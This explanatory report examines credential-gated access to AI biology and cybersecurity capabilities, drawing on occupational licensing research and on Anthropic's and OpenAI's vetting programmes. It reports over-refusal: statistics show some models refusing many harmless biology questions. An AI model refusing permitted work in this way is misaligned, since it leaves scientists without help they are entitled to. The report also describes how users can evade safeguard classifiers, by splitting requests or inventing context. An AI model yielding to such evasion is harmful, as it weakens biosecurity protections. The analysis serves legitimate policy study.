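# Should access to dangerous AI capabilities depend on professional credentials? The evidence from occupational licensing

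## What a credential gate is and the problem it is meant to solve

A credential gate is a rule that restricts an ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) model to people or organisations with a verified professional qualification, post or affiliation. AI companies have built such gates mainly for biology and cybersecurity, where the same help can speed up work on a vaccine or a weapon. Governments have used similar rules for much longer, allowing only licence holders to practise medicine or law, and economists have studied the results for decades. The two problems are less alike than they seem, which limits how far those studies apply to AI.

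### The Fable 5 biology blocks

The American company Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general release on 9 June 2026. A manager there told Fortune (2026) that the company now had enough confidence in its guardrails to offer a model this capable to the public. Under those guardrails, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered most requests about biology and chemistry in Fable 5's place, a switch Anthropic calls a fallback. Across all topics the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, so most customers never encountered them, but biologists did constantly.

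Anthropic had expected the complaints. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), posted on 7 August, explained that the company had deliberately blocked almost all biology because waiting for finer safeguards would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic also announced a revision that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. People could now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and textbook biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

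Much of that restriction remains in the successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design among the subjects that still trigger fallbacks. Anthropic also offers the model underlying Fable 5.2, under the name Claude Mythos 5.2, to vetted organisations through trusted-access programmes, which give approved users abilities that the company blocks for everyone else.

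The August revision distinguished virologists from patients reading a blood test, but it did not distinguish one virologist from another, as a credential gate would have to.

### Why the text of a request is not enough

Anthropic's case for the blocks starts from uplift, the ability a person gains from an AI model beyond what other available tools give them. A model that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to anyone who can get the textbook. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to measure uplift. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude without its safeguards, and biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants with the Claude 4 models of that time scored much higher and made fewer critical errors.

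Making a pathogen takes much more than a written plan. A small laboratory pilot in 2024, in which eight participants carried out basic procedures, found no uplift, but the models it tested are now several generations old. By August 2026, Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor significant uplift. The company singles out biology because a virus can spread far beyond its first target, and because cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have already removed some of the practical obstacles to an attack.

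A company cannot simply remove uplift, because the knowledge that helps attackers is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate work and serious harm. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic's launch announcement gave a newer example. The company tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, which doctors use to carry gene therapies into cells. The models beat specialised protein software at this without specific training for it. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

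Anthropic enforces the blocks with safeguard classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect restricted requests and block them or send them to a weaker model. Staff write rules, which the company calls a constitution, to separate forbidden content from permitted content. They then produce training examples from the rules and train the classifier on them. Any such system will stop some harmless requests and let some harmful ones through. Anthropic deliberately accepts more blocked harmless requests by including a "safety margin" of content that is very likely benign. The August revision narrowed that margin with more detailed rules and new training.

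*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) centres its argument for gates on a problem that no amount of retraining removes. People with good and bad intentions can ask the same question in the same words. For example, a vaccine designer and someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system both need to know which features of the virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A classifier that reads only the question must either refuse both people or answer both. The rest of the conversation is of limited help, since the user wrote that too and can invent a laboratory, a supervisor and a deadline. A user can also split a harmful project into questions that each look ordinary.

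Wybitul proposes using facts from outside the conversation that are hard to fake. The model would refuse the doubtful category by default, and users would unlock it by proving something about themselves. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* suggested that users might authenticate themselves, for instance as certified cybersecurity experts, before they could use certain capabilities. It described such proposals as "currently hypothetical", but two years later Anthropic was taking applications for such access.

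### What a gate can check

A credential gate can check at least five things about a user, though people who favour vetting often speak of "verified users" as if verification were a single check. Evidence can settle some of those things much more fully than others.

| Check | Question | Evidence a company could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Is the applicant the real person they claim to be? | Passport or other official document |
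| Qualification | Does the applicant have the training that the work needs? | Degree, licence, biosafety certificate |
| Affiliation | Does the applicant belong to the organisation they name, and may they act for it? | Confirmation from the employer |
| Stated purpose | What does the applicant say the work is for? | Project description, grant application |
| Intent | What does the applicant actually mean to do? | Nothing that settles it in advance |

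Wybitul's scheme stays in the upper rows of the table. For moderately risky material, Wybitul proposes a one-time identity check, costing under $2 per user, mainly to leave a trail for investigators and to deter abuse. For the riskiest material, he proposes relying on existing certificates that show a person can handle dangerous material responsibly. Both requirements are sensible, but they deal almost entirely with who is asking, even though the argument for them began from the claim that harm also depends on why they are asking.

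In one example of this gap from May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. According to the company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the project involved altering the chikungunya virus in ways relevant to how it spreads and evades immunity. The virus is carried by mosquitoes and can cause severe pain for weeks or months. Such work can lead to vaccines and treatments. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but it placed the work at a military research institute.

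The request would normally have come through a platform that hid its users' location, so Anthropic had no chance to vet anyone. If it had, a passport could have confirmed the scientist's name, a doctorate the training, and the institute the post. The grant application could have set out a purpose that any reviewer would recognise. All of this might have been true, and Anthropic still would not have known whether the scientist intended harm. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times reporter Dustin Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026). Anthropic banned the associated accounts, and stressed that the people in its five biology cases were working scientists and that it did not assert that they intended harm.

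An applicant with no harmful intent may still be working for someone who has it. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science because nobody had told them the overall goal. A microbiologist there could have answered an interviewer's questions about the purpose of their work honestly but incorrectly.

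Anthropic concluded from cases like these that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. The evidence only partly supports this conclusion. It shows that a classifier cannot determine intent in highly technical work, but not that a credential check can, since the people in question were mostly the kind who hold credentials. A gate plausibly adds a real name, an employer who can answer questions, and a record to consult if something goes wrong.

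### Licences, certificates and registers

Occupational regulation is the obvious place to look for experience with such checks. However, US states and territories use its terms so differently that comparison is hard, according to the National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022). The economist Morris Kleiner distinguishes the terms clearly in *Measuring Occupational Regulation by Government* (2015).

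Licensing laws forbid anyone without a licence to do the work for pay, as with doctors. Certification restricts only the use of a title. A chartered financial analyst has passed demanding examinations, but people without the title may still analyse investments and charge for it. Registration requires people to put their names on a list, with little or no test of skill. Home-improvement contractors in Pennsylvania, for instance, must register with the state attorney general and carry insurance, but they do not have to pass a trade examination.

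Licensing is the strictest of these and has spread far beyond medicine. According to Brookings' *Occupational licensing and American workers*, the share of US workers with a licence rose from around 5% in the 1950s to nearly 25% in 2015. States disagree about which occupations need one. Kleiner's 2004 figures show more than 800 occupations licensed in at least one state, but only 65 licensed in every state.

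An AI company that asks users only for a passport runs something close to a register. Requiring a biosafety certificate is closer to licensing, because users without one cannot use the capability at all. Unlike a licensing authority, though, the company restricts only one tool, and an excluded biologist may still practise biology. The company also relies on credentials that other bodies designed for other purposes.

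### Three accounts of why licences exist

The first account is that buyers cannot judge what they are buying. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) made this argument about used cars, and it applies equally well to services. Suppose clients value a good practitioner's work at 100 and a bad one's at 40, but cannot tell them apart. If half the practitioners are good, a client will pay at most 70. Good practitioners who need 80 to cover the cost of training leave the trade. Soon only bad ones remain, and the price falls to 40. Brookings contrasts a tailor, whose hems any customer can inspect, with an incompetent surgeon, whom patients may identify only after the damage is done. The economist Hayne Leland showed in 1979 that a minimum standard can improve such a market, though it is not generally the best possible remedy. He also warned that a profession that sets its own standard is likely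 to set it too high, which matters for any credential gate.

Economists have resisted concluding from this model that licences should be compulsory. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that such markets are common but found that a minimum standard may or may not help, so their existence alone cannot justify licensing. Milton Friedman thought certificates would be enough. As the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Milton Friedman* (2022) presents his argument, trained barbers can display their certificates, and customers can decide for themselves whether to use a barber who has none.

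The roles in this account are reversed for AI access, because the biologist who wants Fable 5's help is the customer, and the seller is the one who cannot tell good customers from bad. Friedman's remedy, certification, also fails here. A certificate protects only people who can read it and refuse to deal with its holder, and the people whom a biological weapon would harm have no part in the transaction.

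The second account does consider third parties, and justifies licences by the harm that bad work does to them. Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, chose medicine because he wanted to argue against the strongest case for licensing. He conceded that harm to the patient alone is a matter between doctor and patient, but that an incompetent doctor who sets off an epidemic injures people who never agreed to anything. He still rejected medical licences. Of the three accounts, this one transfers best to AI, and his epidemic is close to the situation that AI companies describe, although the epidemic in his example starts with a mistake.

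The third account is that licences keep competitors out, to the benefit of those already inside. Friedman compared them to medieval guilds, with the state assigning "power to members of the profession", in a phrase quoted by Lehigh University. *Economics of Occupational Licensing*, a chapter in a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, noted that complaints about unlicensed practitioners did not come from consumers, and inferred that officials ran the laws to raise practitioners' incomes. George Stigler argued more generally in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. When insiders shape the rules of entry in this way, it is called incumbent capture. This can happen without bad faith, since established laboratories could sincerely believe that only places like theirs are safe.

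### Incompetence and malice

The first two accounts assume that harm comes from mistakes, as when a surgeon's hand slips or a doctor misses an infection. Licensing is meant to prevent such mistakes by requiring proof of skill. Kleiner's *Regulating Occupations* defines it as a process in which government admits those who can show "some minimum degree of competency". Licensing boards also apply "good moral character" standards, as the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Occupational Licensing* points out, but they mostly require training, examinations and fees.

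The main fear about AI help with biology is deliberate misuse. In 2025 Anthropic worried mainly about a malicious person with a basic scientific education. At the launch of Fable 5 it added well-resourced malicious actors who want help with highly risky research. A competence test cannot distinguish either from equally skilled honest applicants, and it can favour the more dangerous malicious applicants, because skill makes them more capable of harm. Even a solid finding that stricter licences reduce botched work would therefore be weak evidence that a credential gate stops malicious users.

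The two problems overlap in the risk of accidents. Someone without laboratory training who follows a model's instructions into work beyond their skill could infect themselves, and then other people, while meaning no harm. A minimum standard of training addresses that risk directly, and here the research on whether licences make work safer is relevant to AI. But such a standard covers only part of the accident risk. One of Anthropic's five biology cases concerned a scientist in a credible institutional setting who was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, and the company listed costly laboratory accidents among the dangers of that work too.

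## How current AI access programmes decide who gets in

OpenAI does not ask for a professional licence in its entry terms for biology research, and Anthropic does not ask for one in its rules for cybersecurity work or its descriptions of its biology programme. Both companies mainly vet organisations and the work those organisations say they will do. An approved organisation then chooses which of its people get access.

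An invented vaccine start-up of five people shows how this works. The founder has a doctorate in virology, two employees run the laboratory, a software engineer without a biology degree runs the protein models, and the fifth person manages the office. They are developing a vaccine against chikungunya, the virus in the grant application that Anthropic's classifier blocked in May. They want an AI model to redesign a surface protein so that it keeps its shape inside a vaccine. They also want it to predict which mutations would let the virus escape the antibodies the vaccine triggers, so that they can target a part of the virus that cannot easily change.

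### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Without approval, the start-up can buy Fable 5.2 like anyone else, but one of Anthropic's weaker Opus models will handle its research questions instead. Approval gives it Mythos 5.2, with safeguards that allow professional research.

The value of access depends on the task. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September 2026 announcement of the previous version, described a test in which Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to bind to 12 chosen targets and outside laboratories checked the results. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field. But Opus 5.5, the model that unapproved users get, is close behind on some of this work. On a later protein-design test, Anthropic reported 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off. The start-up might lose little on its first task by staying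 with Opus, if Opus's safeguards allow the requests.

Anthropic expanded biologists' access to its models in stages. In late August, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists worldwide, but biologists who accepted one could still use only Opus-class models for their research. By early September, the company had enrolled the first participants in the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. The programme opened more widely on 17 September. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described the programme as "recently expanded" and invited applications from organisations doing beneficial biomedical research.

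Early reports of the September opening described two kinds of grant. A Standard Use grant covers a team and comes up for renewal every year. A High-risk Use grant covers a single project for six months, and Anthropic removes its life-science safeguards for that project. According to those reports, Anthropic monitors whether use under either grant matches what the applicant declared. The programme began with Mythos 5.1 and now offers Mythos 5.2.

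The start-up would probably need both grants. Redesigning a protein for a vaccine is ordinary professional research, which suits a Standard Use grant. Predicting how a virus escapes antibodies seems to call for a High-risk Use grant, because a classifier cannot tell the intent behind such a question. Six months is short in vaccine development, so the founder should expect to apply more than once.

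Tying access to a declared project lets Anthropic compare a user's requests with that project. If a company has declared work on chikungunya and its staff begin asking about smallpox, a reviewer can spot the mismatch without guessing anyone's motives. The method is much weaker against an insider who misuses genuine credentials and approved access, if the declared project already covers the knowledge that person wants.

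The software engineer would probably get access along with the virologist. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that the company issues a grant to an organisation, whose administrators then assign it to a group of people. In a firm this small, the administrator is likely to be the founder. Anthropic's published account of this step includes no check of each person's degrees. That is sensible for a mixed team, since the person operating the model may be a programmer, but it means Anthropic relies on the founder's judgement about the other four people.

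Approved users also give up some privacy. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default so that it can monitor for misuse. It is preparing an alternative for large customers, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs automated monitoring on records stored in the customer's own cloud systems. Anthropic said in September that the customer would handle any human review by default. This suits a drug company that does not want to share unpublished research, but it also leaves employers to investigate their own staff for misuse. In the meantime, some cybersecurity customers with an existing exemption from data retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic mentions no such exception for biologists.

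When Mythos 5.1 came out, Anthropic limited it to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the government to admit more, both in the US and abroad. A start-up in Lyon or Nairobi would have had to wait, however qualified its scientists were. Anthropic's current product page for Mythos does not mention a country limit, but it refers to "vetted organizations", and the November invitation was also addressed to organisations. In September, the company had described its two programmes together as serving vetted individuals as well. A virologist with every relevant credential but no employer would fit the September description but not the later ones.

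### OpenAI's routes for biologists

OpenAI splits its biology access by model. Trusted Access for Biology Research covers the general-purpose models that most customers use. GPT-Rosalind, a model built for the life sciences, has its own application process.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is both the application form and the contract for the first route. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation with the organisation, and their authority to apply on its behalf. A doctoral student, for example, can show a passport and a university email address but has no automatic right to commit the university to a contract. The research purpose must also fit the organisation's mission, and OpenAI can ask for more documents before approval or at any time afterwards.

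OpenAI's broad list of approved uses includes vaccine development, genomics, public-health work, regulatory compliance and supervised scientific education, so a student could use the model under a university's approval. It also includes "life-sciences diligence", which would cover an investment fund studying a biotechnology company it might buy, even if the fund employed no laboratory scientists. A rule that admitted only people with biology doctorates would exclude both the student and the fund.

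OpenAI pays more attention to what happens inside the organisation. Applicants confirm, by ticking boxes, that they have:

- misconduct policies and channels for reporting concerns, such as protection for whistleblowers;
- basic insider-risk controls, for example regular reviews of who has access, separation of duties for people with special privileges, and background checks where appropriate;
- a named person responsible for watching for insider threats and overseeing use of the programme.

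The customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected or actual unauthorised access, misuse or breach of the terms. It must also update its application form if anything in it changes. If a third party makes a claim arising from use that broke the terms, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, unless it is a government body that the law forbids from agreeing to this.

These demands are reasonable for a pharmaceutical company with a compliance department, but a five-person start-up would struggle to meet them in substance. The founder can prove identity, affiliation and authority in an afternoon, and vaccine research clearly fits the company's mission. Separating duties is harder when one person signs the contract, manages the accounts and leads the science. That person would probably also be the named lead for insider threats, so OpenAI would be relying on the founder to report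 any misuse within 24 hours, even if the founder were responsible for it.

The indemnity would also work differently for the start-up than for a large firm, which has assets to lose and therefore a strong reason to police its staff. The start-up may have only a year's funding and some rented laboratory space. Its promise to cover OpenAI's costs could bankrupt it, and that risk might make an honest founder careful, but the company could not pay for the damage from an outbreak. The prospect of a lawsuit would not deter a founder who meant to cause an outbreak.

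Access to GPT-Rosalind is more restricted. When OpenAI launched the model in April, it limited access to qualified business customers in the United States, and named the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, the Allen Institute and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher among the organisations it was working with (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). On 11 September OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide. To qualify, an organisation must do legitimate research with clear public benefit, have governance and safety oversight to prevent misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure, well-managed environment.

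The start-up would easily satisfy the first principle. OpenAI gives no minimum size for the other two, so a small company with well-run accounts and written policies could qualify. But the launch arrangements were clearly designed for bigger customers. OpenAI named the consultancies McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and Bain as partners who could help organisations fit the model into their systems. For everyone else, OpenAI released a free plugin, available without vetting, that connects its mainline models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. The start-up could use it from the first day for literature searches and protein structures while waiting for a decision about Rosalind.

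OpenAI's help pages also describe the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is for "select institutions" that already have service agreements with the company. These institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks help with weaponisation. An institution asks its account representative for an application, so a start-up without a representative cannot see the form. Applicants are therefore screened first by their commercial relationship with OpenAI, which is some evidence of their size and budget but very little evidence of whether their scientists are competent or honest.

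### The cybersecurity schemes

Security researchers can get access more easily, often as individuals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes two programmes that the company ran side by side for six months. Project Glasswing gave Mythos to organisations that secure the most critical software, while the Cyber Verification Program served other vetted security professionals. On 6 October, Anthropic divided the Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and added Mythos to all of them.

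Ordinary programming does not require approval. Since September, people have also been able to use Fable to find vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers look for in software. Developing an exploit, working code that takes advantage of a flaw, still triggers the safeguards. The programme is for people whose jobs involve developing exploits or other tasks that resemble an attack.

The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the current guide for applicants, this tier is open to organisations and individuals, including independent researchers, volunteers who maintain open-source software, and bug bounty hunters, who are paid for reporting flaws. Individuals must show a passport or other government photo ID, describe the work and accept the terms, and may also have to take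 a live selfie. The guide does not list a degree, certificate or employer among the requirements. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack systems with the owner's permission in order to find weaknesses. It is limited to 75 users per organisation. This is the one place where Anthropic gives personal qualifications a defined role, and the role depends on what else the applicant can show:

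- An established testing firm can offer one proof in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws.
- A company's in-house team must document the company's security programme and confirm that someone with authority approves each test. It can then show that its members hold certificates in offensive security, or offer published work or an edited test report instead.
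- A smaller testing firm without any of the accepted proofs must have been registered for at least a year, and at least two of its testers must hold such certificates. It also needs public information about its services and a recent contract, report or client reference.

Anthropic requires certificates only when a firm lacks a public record. In Kleiner's terms these are certifications, since people without them may still work as testers. A CVE credit is arguably better evidence, because it shows that the firm has found a real flaw and had it recorded, while a certificate shows that someone passed an exam. Neither shows how a tester will behave in future, but two certificates may be the quickest way for a small, unknown firm to be taken seriously. Anthropic has announced nothing similar for small biology companies. If it did, the start-up's virologist could help the application more than a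 sales contact could.

The highest tier, Specialized Access, is for testing systems such as power grids, flight systems and the networks that transfer money between banks. It allows 25 users per organisation. Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government, and the organisation must explain which tasks it cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify an organisation. Anthropic forbids certain activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and "any request with stated malicious intent", which covers only intent that users disclose.

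Anthropic also requires applicants to protect their accounts from theft. Applicants for the two upper tiers must confirm that they use phishing-resistant login methods, that their staff work on devices the organisation controls, and that they carry out background checks. Organisations applying for Defense Access currently need only multi-factor authentication and access keys that they replace every seven days, but Anthropic will tighten those rules on 15 December. These requirements are unrelated to anyone's qualifications, but they may do as much for safety as checking qualifications does, because someone who steals an account gets the access its holder was vetted for.

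Approval covers only an organisation's own systems unless Anthropic agrees to more. A firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate permission for each service. In a managed service, clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and they may not prompt the model themselves. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly. Without these rules, one approved firm could sell access to any number of people nobody had checked.

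OpenAI's cybersecurity scheme, Daybreak, also accepts both individuals and organisations. Some people join both OpenAI's and Anthropic's schemes. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu described applying to Anthropic's programme after enrolling in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, and found the two similar.

The companies are probably more open to individuals in cybersecurity than in biology because independent researchers find many software flaws, and a company that shut them out would lose some of its best defenders. Biologists usually need a laboratory, which usually belongs to an institution. Damage is also harder to contain in biology, because a software maker can issue a fix within days but nobody can recall a virus. These are good reasons for stricter access rules in biology, but they do not fully explain why a computational biologist working alone, who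 needs only a computer, should have fewer options than an independent security researcher.

### Decisions, withdrawal and appeals

The table sets out the published conditions of the four biology routes and Anthropic's cybersecurity tiers.

| Programme | What the company checks | Who decides | How long access lasts | How access is withdrawn | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | The organisation and its declared research | Anthropic, which developed the programme with the US government | Reportedly one year for Standard Use and six months for High-risk Use | No procedure on the product page | None on the product page |
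| Trusted Access for Biology Research (OpenAI) | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, research purpose, insider-risk controls | OpenAI | No fixed period in the terms | At OpenAI's sole discretion, without refund | None in the terms |
| GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI) | Public benefit of the research, governance, security | OpenAI | No fixed period in the announcement | No procedure in the announcement | None in the announcement |
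| Life Science Research Special Access Program (OpenAI) | Existing service agreement, governance, biosafety and security controls, intended use | OpenAI | No fixed period on the help page | No procedure on the help page | None on the help page |
| Cyber Verification Program, Defense Access (Anthropic) | Identity of the person or business, description of the work, account security | Anthropic | No end date in the guide | At Anthropic's sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies | None in the guide; applicants may reapply after seven days |
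| Cyber Verification Program, upper tiers (Anthropic) | The same, plus evidence of authorised testing work, background checks and stronger security | Anthropic, with the US government for Specialized Access | No end date in the guide | As for Defense Access | As for Defense Access |

The second column does not include a professional licence. Research biology has no general licence that a company could ask for, at least in the United States, where the law requires doctors to have one but not scientists who study viruses. The closest substitutes would be a doctorate, a biosafety certificate or a post at a recognised institution. The companies rely mainly on the post, through the organisation that applies. These programmes require credentials in the broad sense that includes affiliation, but they resemble occupational licensing much less than the word "credential" suggests.

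Much of the vetting depends on what applicants say about themselves. OpenAI requires applicants to warrant that their answers are true, which makes a false answer a breach of contract. Anthropic asks cybersecurity applicants for links to registers and certificate directories that it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. But organisations only attest to their background checks and login rules.

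The start-up would have little protection if a decision went against it. A doctor who stands to lose a medical licence can normally demand a hearing, but OpenAI's terms allow it to take any action it considers necessary for the safety of its services or its business, including ending access, and to change the terms by posting a new version online. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme offers slightly more recourse. An applicant who fails can try again after a week with better evidence, and one who qualifies only for a lower tier gets that tier while the review continues. When an identity check fails because of a blurry photograph or an expired passport, Anthropic allows several attempts and then offers a form to contact its staff. These arrangements help with mistakes in paperwork, but an applicant who thinks Anthropic has misjudged their work can only reapply to Anthropic.

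Companies have a fair argument for keeping this discretion, because a hearing that took months would not stop someone who is misusing a model now. They could still suspend access immediately and let someone outside the original review examine the case afterwards. This second review would matter most to small organisations, which are less likely to have an account manager to call.

Users can lose access even if they have done nothing wrong. In the summer of 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 from its approved customers. After the government lifted the controls, Anthropic restored the model for a set of US organisations, with the government's approval.

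## The case for tying access to credentials

Most advocates of credential gates work on biosecurity, and many of them complain that AI models refuse too much biology as well as too little. Different writers have supplied different parts of their argument, which has four premises:

1. Some AI abilities are too dangerous to give to everyone.
2. Blocking those abilities for everyone would waste large medical benefits.
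3. The text of a request does not reveal what the requester means to do with the answer.
4. Verified facts about requesters carry information about the risk they pose, and make them answerable for misuse.

A company that accepts all four should withhold the dangerous capabilities by default and give people access once it has verified the right facts about them.

The first premise predates today's AI models. In *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens* (2007), Steinbruner, Harris and colleagues wrote that in basic biology "compelling good and appalling harm cannot be disentangled". They concluded that no research team, however honourable, should decide alone on work that could endanger a large part of humanity. AI extends this concern to more people. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Massachusetts, wrote in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* (2026) that the best models are making parts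 of expert biological judgement "widely available, cheap, and on demand". It concedes that the point at which a model becomes dangerous is harder to identify in biology than in cybersecurity, because an attacker still has to obtain materials and make the pathogen work in a laboratory.

The evidence on uplift is uneven in the same way. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews a study in which novices with AI help were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. It also reviews a trial of 153 people in which models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve completion of laboratory tasks. The premise is therefore better supported for planning and design than for physical work. It also depends on which attackers gain most and what they could get from open-weight models instead.

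The best measurements for the second premise come from *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a SecureBio test of which biology questions AI models refuse. Specialists wrote 542 questions, some dangerous and some harmless, and put them to 52 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous questions, more than any other model. But it answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, while most models answered more than 98%. The harmless questions it refused tended to be close to dangerous subjects.

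These figures probably understate how much refusals hinder specialists. The test counts it as correct to refuse the general public a detailed question about engineering viruses, even though a virologist may need the answer. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the dangerous questions in May and 73.5% in July, while answering almost as many harmless ones as before. Better filters can evidently prevent some unnecessary refusals without credential checks.

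Wybitul argues in favour of gates that if a company asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, honest users lose nothing, because they can still accept the refusal. This no longer holds if the company also starts requiring verification for answers it used to give freely. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, but those queries would come disproportionately from biologists. Research on who is shut out when entry is restricted tests whether a gate restores the benefit lost to refusals.

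Wybitul also supplied the main argument for the third premise, that a vaccine designer and an attacker can ask the same question in the same words. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) adds that inspecting the model's answer does not solve the problem. Software that compares a newly designed sequence with known pathogens will miss designs that do not resemble them, and nobody can yet reliably predict from a sequence whether a protein will be harmful. The paper instead proposes comparing the answer with the user's declared project, as Anthropic reportedly does. Sequences that look like viral proteins would pass review in work on an influenza vaccine but prompt an investigation in a study of mitochondrial genomes. Schemes that control projects or materials test this premise, since a funder who reads a research plan or a company that receives a DNA order may learn the purpose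 another way.

The fourth premise makes two claims, one about information and one about accountability. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) stressed accountability, recommending "know your customer" identity checks, like those banks make, because they could let a developer trace misuse to a particular user. Feldman and colleagues developed the comparison with banks into a full scheme. A researcher would apply through a university, company or other institution, which would confirm the researcher's identity and vouch for the proposed use. The company running the model would accept endorsements only from institutions it trusts, and reject anyone on a government sanctions list or convicted under biological weapons laws. It would then monitor use, and a person rather than software would decide on any suspension.

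An institution that repeatedly vouched for the wrong people could lose access for its whole staff, and AI companies would share lists of excluded users so that nobody could move to a competitor. The threat of losing access would give a university a strong reason to vet carefully, but it would do less to restrain the user. Someone planning a single attack may not care about losing access afterwards, whereas a money launderer needs a bank account to stay open.

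Several kinds of evidence test the fourth premise. Studies of occupational licensing show whether a qualification predicts careful work, and studies of permits and background checks show whether vetting stops deliberate harm. Research on online verification shows whether a company can establish the facts about a user.

### The NTI framework for biological tools

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out in detail what users should have to show to get access. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, published it in January. The framework covers specialised models trained on biological data, such as those that design proteins, rather than general chatbots.

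Carter and Butchello base the required checks on how dangerous the tool is and how much of it the user receives. They ask less of people who use a model through an application programming interface (API), a connection to a copy that the developer runs, because the developer can watch these users and cut them off. Someone who downloads the whole model can remove its safeguards and pass it on.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | To download the whole model | To use it through an API |
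|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Open to all | Open to all |
| 2, low | General model of protein or genome sequences, not validated by experiments | Identifiable, legitimate user | Open to all |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate user |
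| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on variants | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

A tool's level depends mainly on how much it could help with misuse, for example by making a virus more virulent or getting a DNA order past screening. The level can rise if the tool was trained or validated on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything on record, or is useful across many organisms. Carter and Butchello offer these three features as shortcuts because many developers lack the knowledge of weapons development and likely attackers that a full assessment requires.

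The demands on users build up in three steps:

- Identifiable, legitimate users give a working email address or phone number and show a link to a relevant institution or group.
- Users who need a reason also prove their identity more firmly, for instance with an official document or a video call. They show that they belong to the scientific community through publications, conferences or a company with a relevant mission, and complete training on misuse if it exists.
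- Users who need a specific project supply evidence such as grant papers, proof of institutional oversight or the name of a colleague who can confirm the plans.

No step requires a degree or a licence, and in the first two a "reasonable explanation" can replace the usual evidence, though a good liar could also offer one. Carter and Butchello allowed such explanations because common measures of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions, and they worried especially about scientists in the Global South. The five-person vaccine start-up could probably pass all three steps with the founder's publications, the company's funding papers and a colleague's confirmation.

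When an order resembles a pathogen, companies that make DNA to order often ask for signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello ask for less because an AI tool supplies a design and no physical material. They based their framework on interviews and a workshop with experts, so it reflects what specialists consider workable, but it includes no trial of whether the checks catch impostors.

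### What BioTIER would open to vetted biologists

Marshall and colleagues sort the content of answers instead of tools. They propose a different rule for each of BioTIER's three sets:

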